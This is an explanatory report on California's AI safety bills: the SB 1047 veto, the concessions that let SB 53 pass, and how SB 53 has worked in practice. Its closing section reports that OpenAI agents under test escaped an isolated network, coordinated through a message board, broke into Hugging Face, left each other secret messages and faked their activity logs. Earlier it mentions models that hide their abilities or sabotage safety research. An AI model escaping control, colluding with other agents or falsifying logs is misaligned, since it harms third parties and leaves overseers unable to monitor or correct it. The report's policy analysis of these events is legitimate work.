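The joint poll deserves the most trust because an opponent of the bill helped write it. It found a 37-point lead for the bill, close to the 39 points in July, so AIPI's earlier wording had probably not distorted the result much. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported even more support, but a group campaigning for the bill had paid for the poll.

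### Why 62 percent wasn't enough

Support in the joint poll weakened when respondents learned which public figures and groups stood on each side and what each side said. With that information, 48 percent sided with the supporters, 33 percent sided with the critics, and 19 percent were unsure, cutting the lead from 37 points to 15. The names may not explain the whole drop, since this question also contained new arguments, but the drop suggests that many people had no firm opinion.

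One would expect this of a technical bill that most voters had never thought about. In AIPI's August *Poll*, most respondents even preferred the existing bill to the changes Anthropic wanted, though few can have had a view on pre-harm enforcement before taking the survey. AIPI acknowledged that AI mattered less to voters than other issues, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, called this objection to the polls "highly valid".

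Newsom also had little to fear from California's voters. Term limits barred him from running for governor again, so his next campaign was likely to be for president. Vetoing SB 1047 was unlikely to lose him the votes of people who mildly approved of it, but signing it might have lost him donations from investors who hated it.

Newsom's allies in the coalition had other requests that he could grant instead. On 17 September he signed bills that gave performers more control over digital copies of themselves, which SAG-AFTRA cared about more directly. Union support also didn't guarantee his signature on a technology bill. The day before he vetoed SB 1047, he announced his veto of a Teamsters-backed bill on driverless trucks, having rejected a similar one the year before.

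### The campaign against the bill

As SB 1047 kept passing votes, its opponents focused on Governor Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, the lobbyist whose birthday dinner Newsom had attended in breach of the state's COVID rules. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California, hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. In July it held an event where founders questioned Wiener, and Andrew Ng turned up unannounced to attack the bill. Government Technology reported that Meta held events in San Francisco to rally startups against the bill.

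Trade groups added letters opposing the bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) had eight signatories, including the Bay Area Council and NetChoice. Chamber of Progress also released an AI-generated rock song with the line "veto the chains that hold us down". San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, publicly opposed the bill too.

The most damaging opponent was probably Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker and a friend of Newsom's. On 16 August she called SB 1047 "well-intentioned but ill informed". This was apparently the first time in her decades in Congress that she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill. Wiener and Pelosi's daughter both hoped to succeed her in Congress. White and Korte (2024) wrote in Politico, in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, that her statement was widely seen as an attempt to weaken Wiener.

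That is conjecture, since they named nobody who knew her reasons. Another guess is that she wanted to protect her household's investments, which included between $16 million and $80 million in stock and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. She may also simply have believed what she said, as other Democrats from the area did.

Three of the Democrats who signed the letter asking for a veto, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and other software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill. The American Prospect calculated this from each member's 20 largest contributors. But the total includes gifts from the companies' employees, and anyone who represents Silicon Valley will receive many of those, so it is at least as good evidence of who their constituents were as of why they opposed SB 1047.

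Ball argued in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that almost everyone concerned with AI outside effective altruism opposed the bill. Founders, investors, large companies and many academics did oppose it, but SEIU already supported it when he wrote in August, and SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women soon followed. His description fits the AI industry better than it fits everyone the bill was meant to protect.

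### Could founders have gone to jail?

Y Combinator promoted the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim came from a requirement in early drafts that developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

SB 1047 would not have made founders guilty of perjury for honestly but mistakenly predicting that a model was safe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains that perjury in California means willfully stating something one knows to be false. Wiener made the same point in a letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. Most founders would have had nothing to certify, because their companies trained no covered model.

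Before the August amendments, a developer who knowingly lied to the state about its safety plan could in theory have gone to jail for perjury. Prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win convictions even more rarely, since it is hard to prove what someone knew, but some people worried that an ambitious prosecutor might try. The amendments replaced the criminal penalty with a civil one.

The perjury clause seems to have hurt the bill more than it helped. In *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, Kohler and Klaus (2024) called the clause "arguably extraneous" and thought it helped make SB 1047 a target for criticism.

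### Newsom's reasons

Newsom hinted at his decision on 17 September, in an interview with Marc Benioff, his close friend and the chief executive of Salesforce. According to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), he worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", and said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. The odds that he would sign fell from 46 to 20 percent that day on Polymarket, a prediction market.

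Twelve days later, in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He therefore rejected the argument from OpenAI, Lofgren and others that only the federal government should deal with AI safety. He did not mention open source.

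Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". The premise is reasonable, since a small model trained on biological data might help someone make a weapon. That risk supports adding such models to the bill, but it is a poor reason to leave the large ones unregulated too.

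Newsom's complaint about the exemption for smaller models also fits badly with his concern about a chilling effect. Wiener had included the exemption largely to protect startups and academics, and a law without it would have frightened them more. Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", even though he had just complained about the exemption meant to protect them. Mowshowitz did not believe a broader bill would have had a better chance, and he found almost nobody who did.

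Newsom next argued that the bill imposed "stringent standards" on even basic functions, regardless of whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. *Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took this as a sign that he did not really think the bill too weak. On this reading, he wanted to regulate uses of AI instead of models, which makes his message much more coherent.

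Regulating how AI is used makes sense for a hospital that relies on a model to choose treatments, because the hospital is easy to find and wants to obey the law. It makes much less sense for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because a terrorist will not comply with rules for high-risk uses. The same model might answer customers' questions for one company and help a criminal attack a power grid, and the developer has the best chance to prevent the criminal use before releasing the model.

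Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading and to keep pace with the technology. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", citing the scientists who had helped with it. He dismissed the objection too quickly, because nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations in particular. But the state could have revised that number later, and developers' test results would have supplied some of the evidence Newsom said he needed.

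Newsom could have asked for changes if he thought the bill's scope was wrong. Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office never engaged with Wiener's office while the bill was in the legislature. This is only Wiener's account, though Newsom's office did tell reporters that it did not usually comment on pending bills.

### Donors, industry or doubt?

Many supporters thought money was the real reason. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the recall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). One was Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor who opposed SB 1047. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors is "a scary thing" for someone who might run for president.

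Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* went further, saying that Conway had "reportedly lobbied hard" against the bill and had "seemingly" threatened to ruin Wiener's career. Both claims are conjecture unless someone with direct knowledge confirms them. The donations are on record, but they came three years earlier and don't show what Newsom was thinking in September 2024.

He did not always side with the industry, either. That year he signed a law against addictive social media feeds for children, despite opposition from Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. He also signed a law requiring AI developers to publish information about their training data, with no exemption for small companies.

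Newsom's concern for California's tech industry is the better-supported explanation, because he gave it himself. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he told Benioff, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." California's budget depends heavily on income tax from wealthy people in technology, and it had recently gone from a large surplus to a large deficit. His vetoes of the driverless truck bills are consistent with the same concern.

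Investors do not seem to have shared Newsom's fear. Share prices of the big AI companies barely moved on 17 September, when the bill's chances fell sharply, or on the first trading day after the veto. Mowshowitz argued that Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone in the field, should have risen if SB 1047 had been a serious threat. This is decent evidence about the large companies, but not about startups without listed shares, and a storm that threatened the supply of quartz for chipmaking made price moves on the second date harder to interpret. Newsom could still have acted on his fear even if it was mistaken.

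Newsom may also have been unsure whether to sign. He said the decision might depend on "who the last person on the call was", and described listening backstage as two AI experts argued over the bill. The political scientist Thad Kousser told KQED that a governor who lacked the technical knowledge to predict a bill's effects might think a veto was safer. People would blame him if he signed and companies left, but they wouldn't notice a disaster the law had prevented.

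Divisions among AI safety supporters made that doubt easier to justify. Anthropic had stopped short of endorsing the bill, OpenAI acknowledged the risks but opposed it, and even Gary Marcus, who had defended it, thought the final version was mainly symbolic. But the supporters who found the bill too weak did not lobby for a veto, and most of the pressure came from companies, investors and politicians outside the AI safety movement. A united movement would have helped the bill, but it would still have faced industry opposition and needed the same governor's signature.

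From the record, I think Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because he was worried about the industry, and his allies' access to him probably made that worry harder to ignore. Donors and constituents overlapped so much that we can't tell from the veto alone how much each group influenced him.

### A broad front or smaller bills?

After the veto, Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether people worried about extinction should join a "popular front". He imagined one large bill that would combine SB 1047 with rules to satisfy unions, actors, and campaigners on disinformation and AI ethics.

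Ball replied in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that this "could even work" but that he hoped they wouldn't do it. He thought some of SB 1047's backers did not believe in catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. In his view, people in AI safety were mostly enthusiastic about technology and wary of heavy government, and they would lose that if they became "just another generic left-wing cause". He also feared rules on individual uses of AI, which could require a business to fill in a new form whenever it tried something new.

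He proposed breaking SB 1047 into parts, such as audits of frontier models, whistleblower protections and transparency requirements, and working on them one at a time. He expected a serious effort on any one of them to produce something sensible.

Mowshowitz agreed with much of this. He was willing to accept other groups' demands if the bill also dealt with catastrophic risk, but he would not support a destructive bill just because it would hurt the industry. He also saw a practical danger in a broad coalition, because ordinary liberals and conservatives far outnumber people who worry about extinction and might write the bill without addressing catastrophic risks.

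Supporters had some reason to doubt Ball's offer, since the August amendments had won over few opponents. But the veto strengthened his case in one respect, by showing that the obstacle was the governor, who had just defied the unions and Hollywood. A smaller bill gave him less to object to, whereas a bigger coalition would have helped most in the legislature, which had already passed SB 1047.

A ballot measure would have bypassed the governor and let voters, who had repeatedly favored the bill in polls, decide. Mowshowitz begged people not to try it. One reader asked him whether a ballot measure could really be worse than the extinction risk he thought the veto had increased. The usual objection is that California's legislature generally can't amend a law passed by voters unless the measure allows it, which is a serious drawback when the technology changes every few months.

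## What did SB 53 give up to become law?

SB 53 became law after Wiener dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its ban on dangerous releases and its outside audits. The largest developers must now publish a safety plan and follow it, but they decide what it contains. This was close to the smaller kind of bill Ball had recommended after the veto. In early September 2025, Ball gave SB 53 a roughly 75 percent chance of becoming law that month, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

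### "Trust but verify"

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models and asked it for an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. Li, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. (Anthropic later announced that Cuéllar would become its chief global affairs officer.)

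The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. It endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which developers would disclose what they knew about the risks of their models and outsiders would check those disclosures. The group supported disclosure with the example of tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. Its example for outside checks was energy companies, whose own simulations had predicted serious harm. The group thought independent experts could have helped policymakers act on such predictions earlier. It also doubted that AI developers could find all the dangers in their models by themselves.

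Transformer found it ironic that a group co-led by Li had mostly recommended what Newsom had just vetoed. The group's report recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside evaluation, all of which SB 1047 contained in some form. But Transformer also noted that the report barely discussed legal liability, which companies had fought hard in 2024.

### Wiener's expansion of the bill

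Until July 2025, SB 53 dealt only with CalCompute and whistleblowers, and the Senate passed that version 37–0 in May. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill would also require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The Senate vote therefore doesn't show that senators supported those duties. Wiener called the new text "a work in progress" and invited further suggestions.

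A week later, the Assembly privacy committee strengthened the bill. According to the committee's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), developers would have to say which test results would count as dangerous and how they would respond to them. From 2030, they would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have checked whether a developer had followed its own plan and whether the plan was clear enough to tell, but not whether the plan was any good. The committee chose 2030 because few firms could yet do such work.

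The committee also lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that counted as a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener where the 100 came from and said it seemed like a lot. "We had to pick a number," Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press.

### What a large developer must do

SB 53 applies to frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must manage "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological,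 radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A company with $2 billion in revenue that is preparing a new frontier model must already have a frontier AI framework on its website. In it, the company has to explain how it tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the results, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. It also has to cover risks from models it uses internally. The company must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

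When the company releases the model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and the part outsiders played in them. The report can be part of the model card or system card that most labs already publish. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

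The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a company's safety framework. A company with very weak precautions complies if it publishes them, follows them and tells the truth about them, as it would have under Anthropic's 2024 proposal. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order stronger ones.

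SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, though. By the time SB 1047 passed, its main fines applied only after harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for ignoring its own framework even if nobody is in danger.

The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 after the July committee amendments and as Newsom signed it.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
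|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a detailed plan and carry it out | Publish a more general framework and follow it |
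| Dangerous release | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, with published reasons | Allowed, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Must be able to shut down copies under its control | Must say whether it can | No specific rule |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
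| Whistleblowers | Employees, including some contractors and advisers | Employees, including some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Highest fine | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million, or $10 million for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations | $1 million |
| Who can update the thresholds | A state agency, for the computing limits | The Attorney General | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

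### The cuts before the final vote

The biggest differences between SB 1047 and SB 53 already existed in July. Wiener narrowed SB 53 further in the weeks before the Assembly vote, mostly in a version dated 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes in its 11 September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

The loss of the audits mattered most. They were modest and more than four years away, but they were the "verify" in "trust but verify". As Transformer pointed out, catching a company that broke its own promises would now depend almost entirely on somebody inside speaking up. (California returned to the subject a year later, when it adopted standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.)

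Yet Wiener narrowed the whistleblower section at the same time. The new protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors, including the outside testers labs hire to attack their models. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticizes the law mainly for this narrowing.

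The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* points out that older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, which now includes violations of SB 53. An engineer in another department can therefore safely report that the company has ignored its framework, so calling this protection an "illusion" is too strong. But an engineer who simply thinks the model is dangerous may still have no violation to report.

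Wiener also reduced what companies have to report. In July, the bill counted any theft of a frontier developer's model weights as a critical safety incident, along with the first time a model crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. The final law dropped the second category and kept the first only where the theft leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to report the theft of a model that could help criminals make a virus until somebody was hurt.

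That defeats much of the purpose of a warning system. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute called stolen weights "a huge, huge red flag". The law still requires a report, even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) later reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the narrower law did not cover a hack by OpenAI's models, which Wiener called a mistake.

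The higher revenue threshold affects fewer companies than it might seem to. The Public Press counted five Bay Area companies that the final law fully covers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. The July text would have imposed every duty on a developer with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue. Under the final law, that developer must publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report incidents, follow whistleblower protections and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the fines apply only to large developers, according to the committee's description of the penalty clause.

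A second change in scope got less attention. The July text could cover a large developer's smaller models unless the developer explained why they posed no serious risk, but the final law covers only models above 10^26 operations. Newsom signed the bill even though this change moved it further in a direction he had criticized. His main complaint about SB 1047 had been that it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. His own working group had also warned against thresholds based on a company's size, giving the example of DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with an influential model.

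One could defend Governor Newsom by saying that a disclosure law is less likely than SB 1047 to give the public a false sense of security. But his decision to sign SB 53 fits better with the view that he had mainly worried about the burden on industry.

The cut in the maximum fine, from $10 million to $1 million, affected only companies that repeatedly and knowingly broke the law in a way that endangered people. The July text already limited the fine for a first offense of that kind to $1 million. For an honest mistake that endangered nobody, the limit was $10,000, and a first-time offender had 30 days to fix the problem without paying anything. The final law has no such grace period and sets a single limit of $1 million, a hundredfold increase for minor offenses, although the fine must reflect how serious the violation is.

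A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. The fine is for breaking a disclosure rule, and victims of a disaster could also sue for their losses. The Public Press treated it as the penalty for the disaster itself when it divided $1 million by 50 deaths and got $20,000 per life. Tsalidis thought that even a low fine sends a message, because without one companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply".

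The remaining changes were smaller:

- The public no longer sees risk assessments for models used only inside a company.
- A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.
- Catastrophic risk excludes information already available in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity by the federal government and falls in share prices.
- Cities and counties cannot pass their own rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk.

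The state also cannot demand to see what a company redacts from its framework as a trade secret, according to the Public Press. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General read the full version.

These concessions soon spread to New York, where the legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. It required incident reports within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with California's, and legislators then restored some stronger measures in negotiations, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

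### Who asked for the cuts?

Mebust told the Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had given technical help and that Wiener had talked with TechNet, a trade group. Politico reported "apparent input from OpenAI, others" in a story that KQED linked to. When the Public Press asked who had wanted which edits, Wiener said he could not remember many of the details, and his office said it could not answer.

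In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wrote to Wiener asking him to require less detail in safety plans, accept existing model cards as transparency reports and exclude contractors from the definition of an employee. They objected to the Attorney General's power to change who was covered. They also wanted some protection for companies that made false statements by mistake, and an exclusion for publicly available information. By September they had got all of this in some form.

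They did not get 60 days to correct violations, more time to investigate incidents, or a law based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. Their other requests match the final text too closely to be a coincidence, but that doesn't prove the Chamber caused every change on the list. Other companies may have asked for the same things, and Newsom's office could threaten another veto.

The Chamber's letter also doesn't explain why the audits were removed, because the Chamber wrote it before the committee added them. Whoever asked Wiener to remove them has not said so publicly.

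### Anthropic's endorsement

On 8 September, three days after the last amendments, Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53. It praised the bill for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. Amodei told KQED that the earlier bill had a good idea at its heart, but that its precise tests would have been too rigid and quickly become outdated.

SB 53 met most of the requests Anthropic had made in July 2024. It required companies to publish their plans, follow them and be honest about them, but did not dictate their contents. It created no new agency and did not require checks on cloud customers or a uniform price list. Companies had 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had asked for. The whistleblower rules were also closer to what Anthropic wanted, though they still protected some employees who reported a danger that involved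 no violation.

But SB 53 left out the other half of Anthropic's 2024 plan, which would have made a company share liability if its poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe. In August 2024, Amodei had doubted that publishing plans would be enough.

Published frameworks may still matter in court, since judges and juries could use them to decide what careful developers normally do. Transformer wrote that this might strengthen later lawsuits. But this possibility threatens developers much less than a law that tells courts to consider the quality of a developer's plan.

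Anthropic gave a different reason for thinking the law would work. It argued that labs with increasingly powerful models might be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete, and that SB 53 would stop them. The law would stop a company from quietly abandoning its framework, but the company could still weaken the framework publicly if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

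Anthropic does not seem to have wanted every cut, although the bill required little that the company did not already do. In its endorsement, it asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules, and the July text had gone further on both points. The committee also traced the original $100 million revenue threshold to an Anthropic proposal, so raising it to $500 million went beyond what the company had suggested in public.

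### OpenAI and the trade groups

In a letter to Newsom on 11 August, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked California to treat a developer as complying with state law if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had said the week before that it would sign the European code. According to a passage quoted by PYMNTS, that code already contained many of the requirements California was considering.

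In its introduction to the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a patchwork of state rules and asked readers to imagine the Space Race if each state had regulated transistors separately. It had made the same argument against SB 1047, but now added Europe as an alternative to Congress.

OpenAI's proposal had the reasonable aim of avoiding duplicate paperwork, but it would have removed the central feature of SB 53, because the European code requires companies to write safety frameworks but not to publish them in full. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, called it "very disingenuous" for OpenAI to present itself as a champion of federal leadership when it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. He suspected that the company simply wanted fewer bills.

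OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for. The Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of California's if the federal rule is at least as strict. The provision doesn't extend to the European code. A year later, after its own security incidents, OpenAI was asking California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

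The trade groups still opposed the bill, and Calvin said, "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy." Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. They thanked him for the September changes but objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error and to sending sensitive summaries to a state office that hackers might break into.

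Even so, the concessions probably helped. The Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations registered against SB 1047, while the committee listed six against SB 53 in July 2025. The two counts may not be strictly comparable, but the difference is large. Transformer reported that companies now made most of their complaints in Wiener's office rather than in newspapers. Newsom would also have found a second veto harder to explain, because the bill followed his own experts' advice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* emphasized the concessions to industry in its headline.

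### A different co-sponsor

Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice (now called Encode AI) and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53. The third sponsor this time was the Secure AI Project instead of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

The committee's list of supporters includes neither the Action Fund nor its sister organization. The Center for AI Safety called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047 in its newsletter, but did not explain why the Action Fund was no longer a sponsor, and the other organizations do not seem to have explained it either. Calvin, however, worked on both bills, first for the Action Fund on SB 1047 and then for Encode on SB 53.

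### Why did safety groups accept it?

The sponsors mostly presented the bill's modest requirements as an advantage. In a joint letter of 7 August, Encode AI's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they called them "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". As in 2024, they argued that the state should turn the companies' voluntary promises into legal duties. Calvin and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, made similar points in an Encode AI press release (2025). Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action stressed CalCompute and the lack of federal action, and wanted California to "act now and get this done".

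People who feared extinction also signed the August letter, including Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over safety; Buck Shlegeris of the research group Redwood Research; and Tsalidis, for the Future of Life Institute. Bengio and Hinton supported the expanded bill in July, and both described it as a step toward dealing with the risks. Bengio had called the much stronger SB 1047 a bare minimum, so he was now backing a bill weaker than his own minimum. That makes sense if the alternative was no law at all, which was probably the case after the veto.

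Nearly all these statements came before the last cuts, and the August letter mentioned the audits as part of the bill. The committee still listed the groups as supporters on 11 September, but warned that some organizations might not have had time to reconsider. The letter is good evidence of why the groups accepted disclosure in place of a duty of care, but poor evidence of what they thought about losing the audits.

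Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, gave the best argument for the final version. He told the Public Press that nobody yet knows what harms AI will cause, so California needed "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators target later laws. This also addresses Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis. If frameworks and incident reports reveal a serious problem, supporters of a stronger bill will be able to show a governor evidence instead of predictions.

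On this argument, though, the late cuts matter more than their size suggests, because they greatly weaken a law whose main purpose is to gather evidence. A company need not report stolen weights until someone is hurt, its internal risk assessments stay confidential, and no auditor checks what it has published.

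## Has SB 53 been strong enough?

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell California that its AI agents had broken into another company in July 2026, according to the state office that receives such reports. The state does not appear to have fined anyone under the law in its first eleven months. A watchdog group has used SB 53 to press OpenAI to follow its published safety plan, but the Attorney General used older laws to sue OpenAI over the break-in.

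### What safety supporters expected

Woodside had defended SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and the published frameworks might also help people who sue. Other states can copy a disclosure law fairly easily. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, compares laws in California, New York and Illinois that all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

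Other supporters doubted that the state would learn much. Without audits or liability, the law depended heavily on insiders speaking up, and Winshell had argued that it protected too few of them. Tsalidis preferred New York's original bill, which required a report when an incident merely showed an increased risk of serious harm. A spokesman for that bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include "events that haven't yet led to harm". Within a year, OpenAI's agents had caused such an event in California.

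### The first eleven months

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. A month later, Wiener thought it was too soon to judge, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. He said outside audits might return under California's next governor.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public complaint in February, alleging that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project said that the model had reached that level of risk, but that OpenAI did not seem to have added the safeguards before releasing it.

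OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify what it meant in the safety report it released with the model.

Any law that enforces a company's own rules has this weakness. OpenAI wrote the promise, then explained what it meant when the time came to keep it. Vague wording also makes the law's good-faith defense easier to use. Still, the Midas Project could now accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, while before 2026 it could only have accused the company of breaking a voluntary promise.

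In September, the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint should be easier to settle, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. Neither complaint seems to have led to a penalty.

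SB 53 also allows companies to weaken their plans. In July the Future of Life Institute's safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law may even give a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend such changes, since a company can't break a promise it has removed.

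At a hearing on 10 August, Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". It will probably stay unclear for a while. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to report on incidents until January 2027, and even then will give only anonymized totals, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The Attorney General's first report on whistleblowers is due at the same time. The underlying reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't tell how many incident reports companies have filed, if any.

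SB 53 was intended to produce evidence but has given the public very little so far, though that may improve. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Cuéllar and others, treats the law as still being put into practice, with choices ahead that will also matter outside California.

### Did the Hugging Face break-in count?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems and had confined the models to an isolated network. Agents running on those models reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently looking for information about the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face detected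 and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which the law defines in four ways.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | Did the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
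| Someone takes, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results | No, since nobody has reported an injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | The conduct fits, but the damage was far too small |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results | OpenAI lost control, but nobody has reported an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguably yes |

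The break-in was a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight by models that had escaped their developer's control. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers that kind of conduct, but the break-in caused far less damage than the definition requires.

The deception category is harder to rule out, because the agents' behavior looks a lot like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. According to Mission Local, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, found in an independent report that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

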